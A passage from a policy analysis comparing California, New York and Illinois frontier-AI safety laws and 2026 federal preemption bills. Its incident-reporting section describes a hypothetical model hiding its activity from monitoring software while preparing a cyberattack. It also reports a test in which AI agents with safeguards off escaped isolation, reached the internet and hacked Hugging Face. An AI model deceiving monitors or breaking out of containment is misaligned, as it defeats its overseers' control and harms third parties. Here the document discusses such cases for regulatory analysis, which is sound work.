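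| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, for safety staff, and for other employees who report violations |
| Registration | No | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
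| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### A serious incident on a Monday

All three laws use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), death or injury resulting from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

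Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that one of its models has been hiding its activity from the company's monitoring software. The model is on sale in all three states. It was not being tested at the time, and it had been gathering what it would need for a large cyberattack. The company concludes that this is an incident of the fourth kind. It then has these deadlines:

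- **Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m.** If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must by now have told an appropriate authority, such as the police. The three states have the same rule.
- **Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m.** New York's AI office must have a report. In Illinois, both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general must have one.
- **Tuesday 16 February.** California's Office of Emergency Services must have a report.

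The company could write one report for all three states by Thursday morning and send it to four offices. Each state requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description, and each state's reporting system must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the company learned more later, it could amend the report in every state. California's longer deadline would be of little use, except to give the company more time to investigate before reporting there.

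It is harder to tell when the 72 hours begin. In Illinois, they begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law refers both to that moment and to the moment when the company determines that one has occurred. California counts from discovery. If the engineers had noticed the strange behaviour at 9 a.m. on the previous Friday but not understood it until Monday, New York or Illinois might argue that the report was due on Monday morning. A cautious company would report early and correct the details afterwards.

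The answer could also change if the company had never released the model. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that existed only in California offices and an Oregon data centre. Illinois's incident-reporting rule has no such limit, but the developer could object that the model had no connection to Illinois.

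AI models can cause harm before they are released. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with some safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

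The three laws might not require a report of such an event. Unless somebody was hurt, it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that using an unexpected channel is not deception, or that this behaviour is to be expected in a test of hacking skills. A regulator could reply that nobody designed the test to make the agents escape. The definition seems too narrow if it leaves unclear whether a developer must report an AI system breaking into another company's computers.

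### Is this a national standard?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois, California and New York laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they set a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as elsewhere. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026) had described the Illinois bill in similar terms in May.

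Other lawyers disagree. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes the same complaint about New York, mainly because its 72-hour deadline differs from California's 15-day deadline.

The Monday example supports the first view. A company that meets the shortest deadline meets all of them, and one safety plan can cover the same ten subjects in every state. Developers also publish the redacted Illinois audit report on their websites, so readers in other states get the same information as those in Illinois. For these duties, the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, which is also why opponents object. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

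A company can obey all three laws, so they are not the "conflicting state laws" the same official warned of. The duplication is mostly administrative: two registrations, two sets of fees and three confidential summaries every quarter. Having three enforcers may be the more serious problem for companies, because one misleading statement about a safety plan could lead to lawsuits from three attorneys general, who might disagree about what the company should have said.

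Nothing requires the states to keep their laws aligned. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If California lowered its threshold and the other states didn't, the laws would no longer cover the same companies.

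The three laws also differ in how far a developer can comply by following an equivalent federal standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incident reporting might therefore replace part of the California and New York laws and leave the Illinois law unchanged, unless Congress overrode all three.

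The three laws probably work as a provisional national standard. They cover only catastrophic risk, so they don't harmonise state rules on chatbots, hiring software or deepfakes, which affect far more companies.

Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act already lets its office send incident reports to other government bodies, so the proposal would not need a new law. Sharing could help states notice patterns across incidents, but each additional recipient could also leak sensitive information.

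### The Illinois vote

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026), a software vendor. Nearly every Republican therefore voted for a bill similar to one in Utah that the White House had called unfixable three months earlier. The bill's sponsor, Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

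Negotiation partly explains the margin. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency management agency, Anthropic and the group Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Legislators also delayed the audits by a year and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act. After Pritzker signed the act, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it without criticising it.

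The White House's failure in Illinois is also less surprising given the differences between the state and Utah. Republicans control Utah's legislature, so persuading a few leaders was enough to stop the bill. In Illinois, Democrats could have passed SB 315 alone. Republicans who opposed it would have gained little favor with the White House and would have had to explain a vote against safety rules for some of the world's richest companies. Their support shows that AI safety rules do not divide the parties everywhere, but they might not have defied the president if their votes had mattered.

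### What the companies wanted

The largest AI companies have mostly come to accept these laws. According to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then backed it after Hochul signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that having similar laws in two large state economies was good for policy.

One explanation is that Hochul's changes removed much of what they disliked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier text of the act that required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version requires no audits, and its fines are a tenth as large.

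The laws also require things the leading companies were already doing. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily published safety plans, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A company that already publishes a careful plan faces a fairly small extra cost, and the law makes its less careful competitors publish one too. Supporting a mild law can also be a way to avoid a stricter one. Anthropic's part in the Illinois amendments is a little different, since the final act still requires audits that no other state does.

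Although the four companies accepted disclosure requirements, they did not commit to limits on releasing models when their representatives appeared before New York's City Council in October. According to 張's report, the representatives could not say clearly how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and they would not promise to automatically hold back any model that had not passed an independent safety test. None of the three state laws requires the companies to hold back such models.

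### Do the laws ask too much or too little?

Critics who think the laws require too much object more often to the number of states involved than to the individual duties. Companies can manage three states' laws, but ten might be too many, particularly if each state required its own registration, fee and audit. Airia expects large developers to pass requirements on to other businesses through contracts, so companies far below the $500 million threshold may also be affected. Airia sells products to such companies and benefits if they are worried, but its prediction is reasonable because a developer that must report an incident within 72 hours will want its customers to report problems quickly.

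Companies could also object on free speech grounds. As with California's climate disclosures, that argument is strongest against the risk assessments. It would probably not overturn the incident reporting requirement or most of the audit requirement.

Critics who think the laws ask too little point out that companies write their own safety plans. A state can fine a large developer for breaking its plan, but not for having a weak one. This gives developers a reason to write vague plans, which are harder to break than precise ones. The Illinois audits will not fully solve this, because an auditor has to check whether the company complied with the act, and a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

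The public will also have limited access to incident reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's freedom of information law does not apply to them. The same is true in California and Illinois. All three states will publish only annual summaries that leave out the companies' names. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report might show other people how to repeat an attack. But customers deciding whether to trust a developer won't learn from the summaries whether it had an incident.

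The fines are also small. If one false statement broke all three laws, a company could be fined at most $3 million for a first offence and $7 million for a later one. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $7 million is 1.4% of annual revenue, and Google or Meta would hardly notice it. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits will probably worry the largest companies more.

Finally, the laws use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. A developer that found a more efficient way to train a model could stay below 10^26 calculations and avoid the laws' requirements, however capable the model was. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, noting that smaller companies might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

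On balance, the complaint that the laws require too little seems better founded. The main costs fall on a few very large companies that already do much of what the laws require. The laws are useful mainly because officials will hear about some serious incidents within days and can punish a company for lying about its precautions. Legislators will need to know what is going wrong if they later want to set actual safety standards.

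### Preparing for 2027

New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce its law. On 21 September, Hochul named Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director of the new office and its first full-time employee. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It opened registration on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to sign up.

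Hochul also announced a state research centre that day to study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results. The centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety plans, and the state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). This could partly make up for the lack of audits in the RAISE Act, because a regulator with its own experts is harder to mislead. A week later, James announced a unit in her office to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

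The federal campaign does not seem to have made Hochul more cautious. In September she called Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". On 24 November she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and said AI would be a major subject of her State of the State address, which opens New York's political year (Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She has also said the state could look into a kill switch for AI systems.

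Newsom has also proposed kill switches, two years after he vetoed a bill that included one. In June, California legislators were advancing two AI bills, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The No Robo Bosses Act would stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and the other bill would keep companies from using chatbots to advertise to children.

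From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to do the same for reports from whistleblowers. By the same date, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on which models and companies the law should cover. New York's first report on incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

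## March to December 2026: Congress drafts a national rule and the midterm elections change its prospects

Only Congress can replace the state AI laws with a single national rule, and several proposals for one appeared in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill on 18 March, and the White House published its own recommendations two days later. A bipartisan House group followed with a broad draft in June and a narrower bill in July. None of these had become law by early December. By then Democrats had won control of both chambers from January 2027, and one of the House sponsors was revising the bill so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

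### What the White House asked Congress to do

Trump's order had told his advisers to recommend a federal law. They produced four pages of principles, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and lists three things that states should not be able to do:

- regulate the development of AI, which the White House considers inherently interstate
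- unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it
- penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law

States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centres and control of their own use of AI.

The first item would end most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The second is much harder to apply. For example, Colorado's new law makes a lender explain a rejection if software materially influenced it, but not if a loan officer decided alone. Congress or a court would have to decide whether that is an undue burden on using AI. The third could protect a company when other people use its image generator to make sexual deepfakes, unless the states' power to protect consumers took priority.

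The framework would also protect fewer child safety laws than many legislators had assumed. Under Trump's order, the federal bill was not supposed to preempt such laws. The framework's proposed exemption covers "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law written specifically for companion chatbots is not generally applicable, so Washington's or Nebraska's might not qualify. Another passage mentions "particular laws to protect children", but only as an example of general laws. States that chose to regulate chatbots because the subject seemed safe from preemption could therefore still lose those laws.

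In exchange, the White House proposed some federal rules. AI services that children are likely to use would have to check ages and reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Congress would also consider protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. But the White House opposed creating a new AI regulator, and for the most capable models it proposed only that national security agencies understand them and plan for the dangers. Frontier developers would have avoided state rules without facing federal ones, much as under the 2025 moratorium.

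### How states and industry responded

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once, but a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, as *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) noted. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said the framework lacked "strong accountability for AI companies". Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the FTC, saw it as an attempt to "build a larger tent", because it covered electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as well as preemption.

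Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized Trump's AI framework, and noted that it conflicted with laws in both Democratic and Republican states. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom said Trump was trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe", according to the Daily Herald. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework "thin on details".

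Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the White House's legislative framework. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* also praised it, welcoming its clear instructions on preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that had complained about inconsistent chatbot laws, supported it too, and its president, Matt Schruers, warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

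*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed. The job-loss estimates for Colorado have the same weakness, but the general point is reasonable, because if state rules did slow adoption noticeably, the lost output would matter far more than lawyers' fees.

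Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that anything like the framework would be "incredibly hard" to pass even with Republicans in charge. Disagreements over AI did not follow party lines, and they overlapped with older arguments about technology that Congress had never settled.

### Blackburn's "one rulebook"

Senator Marsha Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, so her support mattered. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents her bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as a way to write the president's order into law and create "one rulebook". But the bill is much stricter than the president's proposal. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the bill runs to nearly 300 pages, places a duty of care on AI developers and phases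 out websites' legal protection for what their users post.

The draft Senate bill also leaves states considerable freedom. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would preempt certain state AI rules but expressly let states adopt stronger protections than its own. A general savings clause might also preserve many consumer protection laws. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* therefore describes the bill as a federal floor.

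Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* instead describes the bill as preempting state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it seems to refer to the plan Blackburn previewed in December 2025, before she released any legislative text. Under the March version, companies would have one national set of duties and possibly several stricter state sets on top.

Blackburn called the White House framework a "roadmap" and welcomed the administration to the discussion. Combining it with her own proposal would have been difficult, because the framework warns Congress against "open-ended liability", while the proposal's duty of care would let courts decide after the event whether a developer was careful enough.

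### The June draft and its three-year limit

The debate changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials, who had for months dismissed worries about AI's national security risks. At the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

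Days later, on 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

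States would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. They could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts the main state laws into three groups:

- The draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, turning similar duties into national ones that state attorneys general could help enforce.
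- It would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of another California law that makes companies watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.
- It would preserve laws on deployment and use, general laws on subjects such as civil rights, privacy and labour, and lawsuits over defective products.

Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The only difference is that Congress would supply a replacement for the federalised laws. It would not supply one for AB 2013, except for the largest developers' safety disclosures. xAI would have gained three years of relief from AB 2013 without winning its lawsuit.

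The draft was a more serious offer to Democrats than the moratorium because it included duties they wanted. State attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and sue under the federal law, so enforcement would not depend on an administration that might prefer not to act. The three-year limit would force Congress to reconsider the arrangement after seeing how it worked. Jung (2026) thought this kind of bargain was unavoidable, even with all three branches of the federal government involved (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

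But the limit did not reassure many opponents. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared Congress would stop them from dealing with the worst effects of AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said the bill turned the floor created by state laws into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the safeguards were too weak to justify preemption. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping.

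Some opponents wanted less regulation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry, civil society and labour groups among the critics, but described the draft as the best chance so far of significant federal action.

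### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded by dropping most of the draft and keeping the part about frontier models. They introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from the states. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In several ways it goes further:

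- Commerce Department regulations would set minimum requirements for safety plans, so a company could not satisfy the law with a weak plan of its own.
- The largest developers would hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the organisation must report at least every six months.
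- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.
- Companies would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not it injured anyone.

The last change would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting an incident like OpenAI's in July, which the three state laws might not cover. However, the bill does not define "loss of control".

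Section 9(b), the preemption clause, bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. Section 9(c), the savings clause, exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and a state's own purchase and use of AI.

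This is far narrower than the June draft. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it requires summaries of training data in general, while Section 9 covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk. The list of preempted subjects also omits whistleblower protection, so California and Illinois could keep their protections. But the preemption has no expiry date.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But because the clause uses the word "new", a state could argue that duties already in force are not new, or that a duty identical to a federal one adds nothing new. Judges usually begin with the text of a statute, and some give little weight to what its sponsors say about it. If Congress wants to displace those three laws, it would be safer to say so in the bill.

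The bill also protects a wider group of companies from state rules than it regulates. Its reporting duties apply to frontier developers, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as any company that builds, trains or owns a model, and the section's passage on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from a company whose model falls just below the computing threshold, even though the federal law would not require them either. The state could counter that the heading refers to "frontier AI".

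More efficient training could make this gap larger, because the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it.

### The Illinois audit under four proposals

Illinois's audit requirement is a useful test because no other state has one. Suppose that Congress had passed each proposal before the first Illinois audits in 2028:

| Proposal | What happens to Illinois's rule | Federal audit instead? |
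|---|---|---|
| House version of the 2025 moratorium | Unenforceable until 2035 | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably preempted for three years | Yes |
| H.R. 9925 as introduced, July 2026 | Preempted with no end date | Yes, a very similar one |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Survives if it is more protective | Yes, as a minimum |

The moratorium covered state laws regulating AI models, including the Illinois act. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* mentions an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, but Illinois enforces its act with civil fines. The later Senate version tied the moratorium to broadband money, so Illinois could have kept its audits by giving up that money.

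The June draft's effect on Illinois's audits is slightly less certain. Illinois might argue that the audits also check how a company manages models after release, which is not development. But Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the laws to federalise, and most of what an auditor would examine concerns how the company builds and tests its models. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Illinois could have begun its own audits in 2030.

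H.R. 9925 lists third-party auditing as a preempted subject, so Illinois would lose its audit rule unless the argument about the word "new" succeeded. Audits would hardly change, because the federal version has almost the same rules on frequency, independence, confidentiality and publication. The Illinois attorney general could sign up to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal law.

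However, the two audits would not cover the same companies. Illinois counts revenue, and applies its rule above $500 million a year. The federal bill looks at the past three years and requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI. Take two companies that have both trained models above the computing threshold:

- **Company A** earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development in three years. Illinois would audit it, but the federal law would not.
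- **Company B** is a start-up that has earned $100 million in three years and spent $2 billion. The federal law would require an audit, but Illinois's would not.

Under H.R. 9925 as introduced, Company A would face neither audit, because Illinois could not enforce its rule even against developers the federal audit does not cover. If the bill instead set a minimum standard that states could exceed, Illinois could presumably still audit Company A.

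### Trahan's revision, and what "more protective" means

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The revision changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, she had not released the full text by 29 November. Which state laws would stand depends largely on how that text defines "more protective".

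Sometimes it is easy to tell whether a federal or state rule protects people more. California allows 15 days to report an incident, so a federal deadline of 72 hours would be more protective and would replace California's. The Center for American Progress (2025) recommends the Clean Air Act as a model for combining a federal baseline with stronger state laws. Air pollution suits this approach because regulators can express many limits as numbers, and a lower number is stricter.

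Most AI safety duties are harder to rank. A state might, for example, require reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents in which someone is hurt. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether speed matters more than breadth. If it compared them one provision at a time, the state's deadline might still apply to injuries, and the federal rule would govern everything else. A company could obey both, but it would have only hours after discovering a problem to work out which rule applied.

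Illinois's audit raises the same question about coverage, because it is more protective than the federal rule for Company A and less protective for Company B. A well-drafted bill could sensibly apply the state rule to Company A and the federal rule to Company B. A bill that only preserved "more protective laws" would leave judges to decide which rule applied to each company.

The same law can also protect people in one way and endanger them in another. If a state made companies publish unredacted audit reports, customers would learn more about the risks, but so would anyone looking for a way to steal a model. A developer could argue that such a law makes people less safe, and the state would answer that secrecy lets developers hide their failures. A judge has no obvious way to settle that dispute. Congress could let the Commerce Department decide, since it has more expertise, but the department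 also answers to the president, and the current president wants fewer state laws.

Floor preemption appeals to states because their legislators could still act if Congress set a weak standard, if an administration refused to enforce a strong one, or if a new danger emerged before Congress agreed on how to address it. A floor would probably not be chaotic for frontier developers at first, because the existing state laws are so similar that a company can obey all of them at once.

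The industry objects that it would take on new federal duties and get little in return. Companies would still face separate state registrations, fees and attorneys general, and any state could add a stricter rule the following year. Past deals on preemption worked because businesses preferred one demanding federal law to many state ones. Without a single law, companies have less reason to support the bill. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising H.R. 9925 in July, when the bill still set a ceiling on frontier rules.

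### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the elections of 3 November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight of AI companies.

AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Smith notes, so the vote should not be read as a verdict on preemption. Voters may well favour stricter rules, as most Utahns did in the January polls on Fiefia's bill, and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The stock market is not much better evidence. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, but Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

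Groups on both sides had spent money to influence politicians. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The AI and cryptocurrency industries had tried to influence Illinois politics earlier in the year, and PBS wrote of the effort in a March headline, "It didn't go well".

The election was not the only pressure on Trahan to change her bill. Her support for preemption had drawn criticism even before she released the June draft, and she had already narrowed the draft once, in July. The election still probably strengthened her position. In a Republican House she needed a bill that Republican leaders would bring to a vote, but from January her own party will decide which bills reach the floor.

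Democrats still cannot pass a floor by themselves, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Republicans can no longer rely on reconciliation, the procedure they tried to use for the moratorium, because it helps only a party that controls Congress. Each side can now block the other's preferred version, so a broad ceiling is very unlikely before Trump's term ends in 2029 unless Democrats get major concessions in return.

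A compromise on frontier models is more plausible. H.R. 9925 has sponsors from both parties, and the disagreement is now mostly about one clause. One possible deal would set a federal floor and bar states from adding duties on a few subjects, such as registration and report formats. Another would restore the three-year limit. But Democrats might prefer to wait, since the state laws remain in force unless Congress acts.

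### Trump's statements in the autumn

Trump's position was hard to follow. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

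In early November Trump sounded more open to regulation. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, the day Trahan released her revision, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

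These statements are not strictly contradictory, since a president could support voluntary testing, or a few narrow rules for the most dangerous models, and still oppose anything he considered robust. They do suggest that Trump took the risks more seriously in November than in September. But his remarks were about how strict the rules should be and did not settle who should write them. A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, set a maximum that they may not exceed, or leave state laws in place.

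Federal policy towards the states did not visibly change. The December 2025 order and the March framework's request that Congress stop states from regulating AI development both remained in place. The clearest shift in policy had come in June with the voluntary reviews, which place no limits on state laws. It is uncertain whether Trump would sign a bill like H.R. 9925. The bill's power to suspend a dangerous model goes well beyond voluntary review, and the suspension procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

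### The last weeks of the old Congress

The period between an election and the new Congress is a natural time to attach a controversial measure to a must-pass bill. Republican leaders had tried that tactic with the defence bill in 2025, but they do not appear to have tried it again by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast mentioned no such attempt in its 29 November account of the dispute, and described the industry as taking its case to the next Congress "after a run of setbacks".

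They still had a few weeks to try. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 would have to reintroduce it. The RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.
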